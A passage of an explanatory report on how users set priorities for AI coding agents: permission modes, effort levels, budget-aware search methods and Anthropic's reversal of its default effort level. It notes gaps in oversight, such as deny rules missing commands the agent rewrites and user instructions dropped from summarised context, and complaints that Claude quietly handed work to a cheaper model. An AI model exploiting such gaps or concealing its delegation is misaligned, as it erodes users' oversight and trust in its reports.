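| dontAsk | Take only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance |
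| bypassPermissions | Do almost anything, without safety checks |

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and command by default when Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026. By November, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode unless user, organization or project settings specified another mode. In auto mode, a classifier can block actions, and if it blocks three in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

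Plan mode comes closest of the six to asking about priorities. The owner sees the proposed work before the agent edits anything, and he can change the plan or send it back. But the approval prompt offers him different ways to carry out the same plan, such as approving each edit or letting the agent work without approving each one. He can compare a quick fix with a long one only if the agent includes both in the plan.

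Users can add rules about particular tools in any mode. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including bypassPermissions. An instruction in the conversation is weaker. If a user writes "don't deploy until I've looked at it", the auto mode classifier treats this as a reason to block a release. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each decision, and when a long conversation fills the model's context, Claude Code may replace the user's message with a summary that omits the instruction. Anthropic therefore advises users to add a deny rule when they need a guarantee. Deny rules can still miss some commands because they match a command as the agent writes it. In a configuration called Code Mode, the agent can run commands in forms the rules don't match.

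Approvals given in conversation are narrow. Telling Claude that it "can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of some code) doesn't lift the block on doing so. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one action.

Standing instruction files can express priorities that no menu offers. Claude Code adds a file called CLAUDE.md to its requests, and the owner could write in it: "Don't sign up for anything with a monthly charge without asking me. Test payment changes on the test site, even if it takes a day longer." But the model reads these instructions as text and may not follow them, as the *TellOnce* test showed. In auto mode, the classifier also sees the file, so it may catch some violations.

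When software can enforce part of a rule, it makes sense to put the rule in both places. The owner can deny the command that publishes to the live shop and explain in the file when he is willing to publish. He can't write a deny rule for "stop investigating once more speed isn't worth the wait", because no particular command breaks that instruction.

### Planning within a budget

Once a user has set a budget, the agent still has to decide how to use it. Two research groups have tested methods for this on search agents, which answer questions that need several lookups. The questions were fully specified and had known answers. The researchers set the budgets, so the agents never had to find out what budget a user wanted.

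Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, present the Budget-Aware Value Tree, or BAVT. The agent keeps several lines of search open. After each step, the same language model estimates how much progress that step made, and the program raises or lowers the value of the line accordingly. If the step helped, the agent continues in the same direction, and if not, it tries a different one. The program chooses the next line to extend at random, with weights that depend on the remaining budget:

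weight = value^(1/r)

Here r is the share of the budget left, for tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower. If two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. The agent therefore explores at first and commits as the budget runs out. If the tool calls run out before the agent has an answer, the program picks the most promising line and makes the model answer from what it has found.

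The researchers compared BAVT with running the same model several times and taking the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of five tool calls, BAVT gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions. Repeated runs reached 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. Doubling BAVT's limit to ten calls raised its accuracy to 38.8%. When the researchers removed the budget weighting but kept the estimates of progress, accuracy with ten calls fell to 30.9%.

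BAVT generally keeps looking for a better answer until the budget is gone, even after it has found an answer. This suits a user who has already paid for 20 searches, but not an owner who sets a $5 cap and would be delighted if the job cost 50 cents. The cap sets the most he will spend, but doesn't specify how much improvement he expects for each dollar.

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, added a controller to a search method based on BAVT and tested it with much smaller budgets, from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. At each step, the agent can search, split the question into parts or answer. The controller gives each option a score:

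score = max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) / cost

Progress is the expected improvement. The structure term covers signs that an answer would be premature or that the search is going in circles. The penalty discourages more searching when the budget is tight. Fixed rules then exclude some choices, such as answering a complicated question without a minimum of searching. The researchers call the score a value of information, but it is a hand-built estimate of usefulness per unit of budget. Unlike the decision-theory formula, it doesn't average over possible answers. A final step corrects small errors in the form of the answer, such as "yes" for "no".

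With Qwen3-32B, the method beat BAVT in 15 of 16 combinations of question set and budget. It beat BATS, which puts the remaining budget in the model's prompt, in 10 of 16. Results with a larger Qwen model were more mixed. The researchers counted any answer that went over budget as a failure, so some of the lead may come from staying within the limits rather than choosing better searches.

They attribute most of the gain to the budget penalty. In a test with two calls and 300 tokens, removing the penalty lowered the average F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answer's words, from 0.52 to 0.38. But removing any one of the controller's other three parts lowered the score almost as much, to about 0.40, which is roughly BAVT's score. The size of the advantage over BAVT is also unclear, because the scores in this test imply gains of 15–40%, while another comparison in the paper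 gives 6–18%.

A larger budget didn't always improve results. On one set of questions, the full method scored 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens, but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Raising a cap lets the agent do better work, but also lets it collect confusing material.

### What settings can't express

An owner who chooses high effort probably hopes for a careful job, but the agent may not use the extra computation to check its work. It could use the extra tokens to compare designs for the payment step and never try to pay with a real card. Anthropic says that higher effort does make Claude more likely to verify its work, and that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort. But it also says that max effort often brings only a small gain and led Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks. In tests, Smékal also found little benefit from maximum effort on most tasks. If the owner wants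 a particular check, he should ask for it explicitly: "Place a test order before you finish."

One effort level also has to cover work with very different stakes. In a single afternoon, the agent might correct a typo on the delivery page and change how the shop takes payments. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to treat effort as a general preference and not to adjust it for every task. It advises developers to match effort to the task's complexity. But complexity is a poor guide to stakes. Changing a price from $90 to $9 by mistake takes one keystroke, and the difficult analysis of last year's visitors may not matter to anyone.

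The effort setting doesn't indicate how much risk the owner will accept either. A more thorough agent might run more measurements on the live shop and slow it down for customers. The owner can use an autonomy setting to limit what the agent may do there, but that doesn't show how much risk he would accept to get the fix tonight. By default, auto mode blocks actions such as production releases, irreversible deletion of older files and changes to security certificates. Anthropic's list doesn't include spending money, although the classifier might block a server rental for going beyond the request.

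Few settings directly control how often the agent asks questions, and those that affect it usually do so as a side effect. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or other instructions call for them. An owner who turns it on because he is tired of approving file edits therefore also discourages the question about $30 a month. The dontAsk mode goes further and blocks the tool Claude Code uses to ask the user questions. Anthropic designed it for automated runs with nobody there to reply, but an agent that can't ask has to guess or leave the work undone.

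A better control would let the owner set when the agent asks about each subject. The owner might want it to ask about any new monthly charge, never about code style, and about delays only if they exceed a day. A standing instruction file can include these preferences, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that instructions to ask affect models very differently. The numerical penalty that Berant and colleagues trained their model to follow controls more precisely how much the model asks, but it doesn't distinguish between subjects.

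### When a setting is better than a question

Settings don't interrupt the user, and they can be easy to see. According to Anthropic, the effort menu in the Claude chat app marks the recommended level as "Default", so a user can tell whether he has changed it. Settings are also more predictable than an agent's questions. An owner who has blocked releases to the live shop doesn't have to guess whether the wording of a request will make the agent ask first.

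Whether a setting is worth more than asking depends on how stable the user's priorities are. With the utilities from the checkout example, asking before each of ten jobs is worth 90 points if the owner always answers correctly. If he instead chooses a "quick" setting once, which takes 1 point's worth of his attention, he gets 99 points when all ten jobs call for a quick pass. If one job calls for thorough work and he forgets to change the setting, he gets 89, slightly less than by asking every time. If he forgets for three such jobs, he gets 69. If there is one such job and he remembers to change the setting, he uses one more point's worth of attention and gets 98.

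He can do that only if he knows the control exists, understands it and sees the exception coming. In *Sélecteur d'effort Claude Code*, published on codecodecoders, a French developer describes switching from the default level, high, to xhigh "sans trop savoir pourquoi" (without really knowing why). That is one anecdote about an experienced user, and a shop owner has even less to go on. Anthropic advises developers to compare the levels on a set of their own tasks, which is reasonable for a company that runs the same job thousands of times, but not for someone with one slow checkout page. In the coding agent Kiro, a model can even have an internal default level that never appears as a choice.

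Settings for each project solve part of this problem. The owner can make plan mode the starting mode for the shop's code and leave his hobby website in auto mode. In Claude Code, a project's starting mode overrides the user's general one, but a project can't switch on auto mode for itself, so downloading someone else's code doesn't loosen the owner's controls in that way. Project settings are still broad, since the same project contains both the typo and the payment step. Rules for particular files or commands fit the stakes better but take more work to set up.

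The other remedy is to choose effort automatically and let the user override it. Anthropic's models already adapt somewhat within a level. *Steering thinking*, from Anthropic, says that medium effort may involve no thinking for a simple query. Anthropic describes the default as the level at which Claude spends what most people would want on a task, and effort as a "manual override". Option names can be misleading. *Model config* explains that "auto" in an older version of Claude Code only returned the model to its default level. On some newer models, developers can also change the level partway through a conversation, so a program could start the checkout job at medium and raise the level if the agent reached the payment code.

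An automatic system can judge how hard a task is, and BAVT shows that it can also adapt to a shrinking budget. The system has much less evidence of how much the result matters to the owner. If it considers the payment change easy, it will choose low effort when the owner would want care. A developer could reduce this risk by basing the effort level on what the agent is about to access or change, as well as on difficulty, and by showing the choice before the work starts: "I'm treating this as a quick job. Switch to thorough?" The owner could then correct the choice without having to anticipate the task.

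## Which defaults users expect

If a shop owner has never opened the effort menu, the agent uses the effort level the developer chose. Until the owner changes the approval setting, the developer also decides how often the agent stops for approval. To choose these defaults well, a developer needs to know what most users want, how much users differ, and how many dissatisfied users will change the setting themselves.

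The evidence on defaults is mainly about priorities, such as whether speed matters more than quality. Most of it comes from Anthropic and from software developers, so it is only a rough guide to what other users, such as shop owners, would want.

### Claude Code's change of default effort

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with high effort as the default. Some users then reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort had done slightly worse in the company's own tests, but with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March, and its release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

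Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the reasoning on Hacker News, writing that Anthropic tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf and would ideally have launched the model at medium effort. Because Anthropic considered this change important, it announced it in a dialog that let users opt out, then displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. But in the same discussion, the user richardjennings reported learning of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and losing perhaps a day of work to put things right.

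Complaints spread across X, GitHub and Reddit, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The most detailed came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*). She found that Claude used to read several files before it changed anything, but had begun to edit with less preparation, make more mistakes and need more help from the user (Nolan, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, 2026).

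Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, with notices at startup and an effort selector, but most users kept medium. On 7 April it restored high as the default, after users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

The reversal reached customers using an API key or a cloud platform, and those on Team and Enterprise plans, on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans moved back to high only in the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). The March release note had named Max subscribers, so their default was medium for almost seven weeks.

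Anthropic has kept adjusting the default since then. It was the new xhigh level for Opus 4.7 in April and high for Opus 4.8 in May, as Anthropic announced. The default for Opus 5.5 is medium again, though medium on a new model may not be the same tradeoff that Anthropic abandoned in April.

### What complaints and unchanged settings can show

The complaints suggest that users wanted more effort, but the settings suggest that most were content with less. Both are weak evidence of what a typical user wants.

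People mostly complain about the default they have. Anthropic heard complaints about delays when the default was high and about quality when it was medium. A company that relied only on complaints would have concluded each time that the other level was better. Nolan describes the complainers as developers and heavy users, who probably give the agent harder work than most people. Users whose quick fixes worked have little reason to post about them.

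Some of the complaints may also have been about other faults. Anthropic traced the reports to three changes, which overlapped for some users:

| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | From 4 March to 7 April, or later for some | Shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent to users |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to an old session | A bug cleared it every turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices |
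| Word limits in the model's instructions | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Complaints from before 26 March can't be about the bug or the word limits, so they are better evidence about effort. But Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the default changed. Cherny pointed to an earlier change, from 9 February, that let the model decide how long to think. He also suggested that she had mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft research manager, complained of sloppy work with effort set to max, which a medium default can't explain.

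An unchanged setting is just as hard to interpret. Users may keep medium because it suits them, because they missed the notice, or because they don't know what "effort" changes. Nolan reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, another Anthropic agent, couldn't change the default at the time.

The share of users who keep a default is weak evidence of what they prefer. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users would prefer high effort if they tried both levels, and 400 would prefer medium, but only one in five dissatisfied users changes the setting. If the default is medium, 120 people switch and 880 keep it. If the default is high, 80 switch and 920 keep it. Either way, about nine in ten users keep the default and so appear to approve of it.

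The people who switch are more informative. In the example, 120 leave medium and 80 leave high, the same 3:2 ratio as in the underlying preferences. A developer could estimate this ratio by giving random groups of new users different defaults and counting how many leave each one. One kind of dissatisfaction is probably easier to notice, which would bias the estimate. A frozen screen is obvious immediately, while a bug that the agent missed may not appear until the next week. Anthropic kept each default for several weeks, but its account of the episode doesn't report how many users switched in either direction.

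These users had about a month to get used to high effort before Anthropic lowered the default. If medium had been the default from the start, as Cherny would have liked, fewer people might have complained, because they would have had nothing better to compare it with. The episode is therefore good evidence that users object when a developer lowers a default they rely on, but not of which level they would choose if they were starting fresh.

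Effort was at least a setting that Claude Code users could see and change. The word limits also set a priority, brevity over detail, but they were in Anthropic's instructions to the model, so users couldn't see them in a menu. They allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. InfoQ also describes complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. One commenter pointed out that someone working alongside the agent can spot and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

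### How much users let agents do alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measures how people use approvals and interruptions rather than what they post online. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the rise as users gradually coming to trust the agent.

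Some of the rise may be because the people who kept using the tool were more permissive from the beginning. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. The default at the time required manual approval, and new users who approved each action had often not chosen to do so. As with effort, the 20% therefore shows how many people had changed the default, not how many wanted to.

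Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode instead, as Anthropic announced. For the same reason, if most people now stay in auto mode, that won't prove they prefer it.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, which leaves them little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

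The study also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
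| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common reason for stopping is to present a choice of approaches, as the checkout agent does when it offers to fix the query or rework the payment step. Of all the reasons, this is the closest to a question about priorities. But a choice between two programming libraries also falls in this category, and the user may not care which one the agent picks. The categories don't show how many of these choices involved a real difference in money, time or risk, or how many users were glad that Claude had asked.

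The 17% of interruptions for slow or excessive work are more direct evidence that some users want less waiting. They date from before the effort change and fit the complaints about delay that led to it. But they can't show that users care more about speed than quality, because users can interrupt an agent that is taking too long, while an agent that does too little has usually finished before anyone can see what it skipped. "Hanging" may also refer to a technical fault. Claude sorted the interruptions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the sessions by hand.

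Anthropic reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it asks more when it has more to be unsure about. On those complex tasks, Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Neither figure measures whether the questions were good, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

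Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people give an agent more freedom as it becomes more reliable, so a default that suits one model may be too strict for the next. On similar grounds, Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

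In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Many tradeoffs are hidden in the execution, even though this division of labour looks sensible. For example, the owner may decide to have the agent speed up the checkout page, and the agent then decides how many measurements to take, whether to test on a phone and when to stop. Those decisions determine how long he waits and how careful the job is.

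### A common default, a personal default or a forced choice

Economists have studied a similar problem in retirement saving. An American employer that offers a 401(k), a workplace savings plan, can enrol new employees unless they opt out, enrol them only if they opt in, or require them to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) found that requiring a choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the opt-in system. Three months after employees were hired, their savings looked as they would have after thirty months under the opt-in system.

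Many employees who would not have enrolled under the opt-in system were evidently willing to save once they had to decide. That is good reason to doubt that everyone who kept medium effort had chosen it.

Carroll and colleagues also worked out that a forced choice is best when people are very prone to procrastinate and differ widely in what they want. Automatic enrolment has an advantage over a forced choice when people know little about finance, because they may choose badly if they have to choose.

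Software can also personalise the default by guessing what each user wants. Suppose a setting applies to an owner's next ten jobs. As in the checkout example, an owner who wants thorough work loses 10 points each time he gets a quick pass, and an owner who wants a quick pass loses 6 each time he gets a deep one. Choosing or changing the setting takes attention worth 5 points, because a new user must first learn what the levels mean. The table uses these invented figures to show the average loss per user over ten jobs.

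| Users | Quick pass for everyone | Everyone must choose | Software guesses, right for 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% want it quick, and nobody changes a setting | 30 | 5 | 14.4 |
| 70% want it quick, and dissatisfied users change the setting after one job | 4.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 97% want it quick, and nobody changes a setting | 3 | 5 | 12.2 |
| 70% want it quick, nobody changes a setting, and 40% choose wrongly when they must choose | 30 | 33.8 | 14.4 |

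The first row matches the conditions under which Carroll and colleagues recommend a forced choice. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, a common default is better, and guessing does harm because it gives many people a setting they don't want. When users don't understand the options, forcing them to choose can be worse than choosing for them. A personal default does well in two of the rows, but it needs evidence about the user. A new user has no history, so the agent would have to rely on a group average, which can mislead it about individuals. Cherny planned to test a default of this kind, which would give Team and Enterprise customers high effort based on their subscription.

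The level that most users prefer isn't always the best default. If 60% of owners wanted a quick pass, a quick default would lose 4 points per job on average and a deep one only 3.6, because owners who want a deep pass lose more from a wrong guess. The same reasoning could justify Anthropic's return to high effort even if most users preferred medium. An extra minute of waiting is a small loss, while richardjennings lost perhaps a day. But many more people may have waited, and some of the waits were long, so whether high effort is the better default depends on figures that only Anthropic could collect.

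Unlike a retirement savings rate, which can suit someone for years, the right effort level may change from one job to the next. If users choose only once, at the start, they also choose when they know least about what the levels do.

A developer could instead wait until the user has finished a few jobs, then require a choice based on them: "Your last three jobs took four minutes each. With more checking, they would have taken about ten. Which would you prefer from now on?" This suggestion is untested and works only if the agent's estimate is roughly right. Anthropic's dialog in March was similar, but a user who dismissed it got the medium setting, so the company couldn't tell whether that user agreed with the setting or didn't care.

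### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish rules about when a model should ask. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the first version's defaults. By February 2025, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The newer wording puts stating assumptions first, which suits an agent whose user may be away. In practice, the model still decides when a question is "appropriate".

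The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more guidance on actions, using the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the model should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. For the checkout page, restarting a test server is right under almost any assumption about the owner, but renting a larger one is right only if he is willing to pay every month. The rule resembles the comparison of plans described earlier, but it doesn't include a method for comparing them.

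OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. This default is reasonable for missing facts and risk, but it helps less with deciding how thorough to be. An agent that spends three days on measurements has changed nothing outside the test site, so a rule about side effects gives it no reason to stop. The first Model Spec included a default for thoroughness, "Be thorough but efficient", but a model that follows it still has to decide how much time a better answer is worth.

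Anthropic says in its autonomy study that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. But auto mode, the default for most new sessions in its products, discourages such questions. How often Claude asks depends on which influence is stronger, which users can't predict from the published rules.

The developer also has an interest in these choices. When an agent works harder, a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee costs the developer more, while a customer who pays by the token brings in more revenue. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic had lowered effort because it was short of computing power. A spokesperson said that the company doesn't degrade its models to serve demand, and the complaints about delay are enough to explain the change. OpenAI commits in the Model Spec to shaping its models' responses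 for users' benefit and not for revenue, but a commitment about responses doesn't clearly cover the default level in a menu. A developer could answer the suspicion by publishing how much slower and how much better the next level above each default was in its tests.
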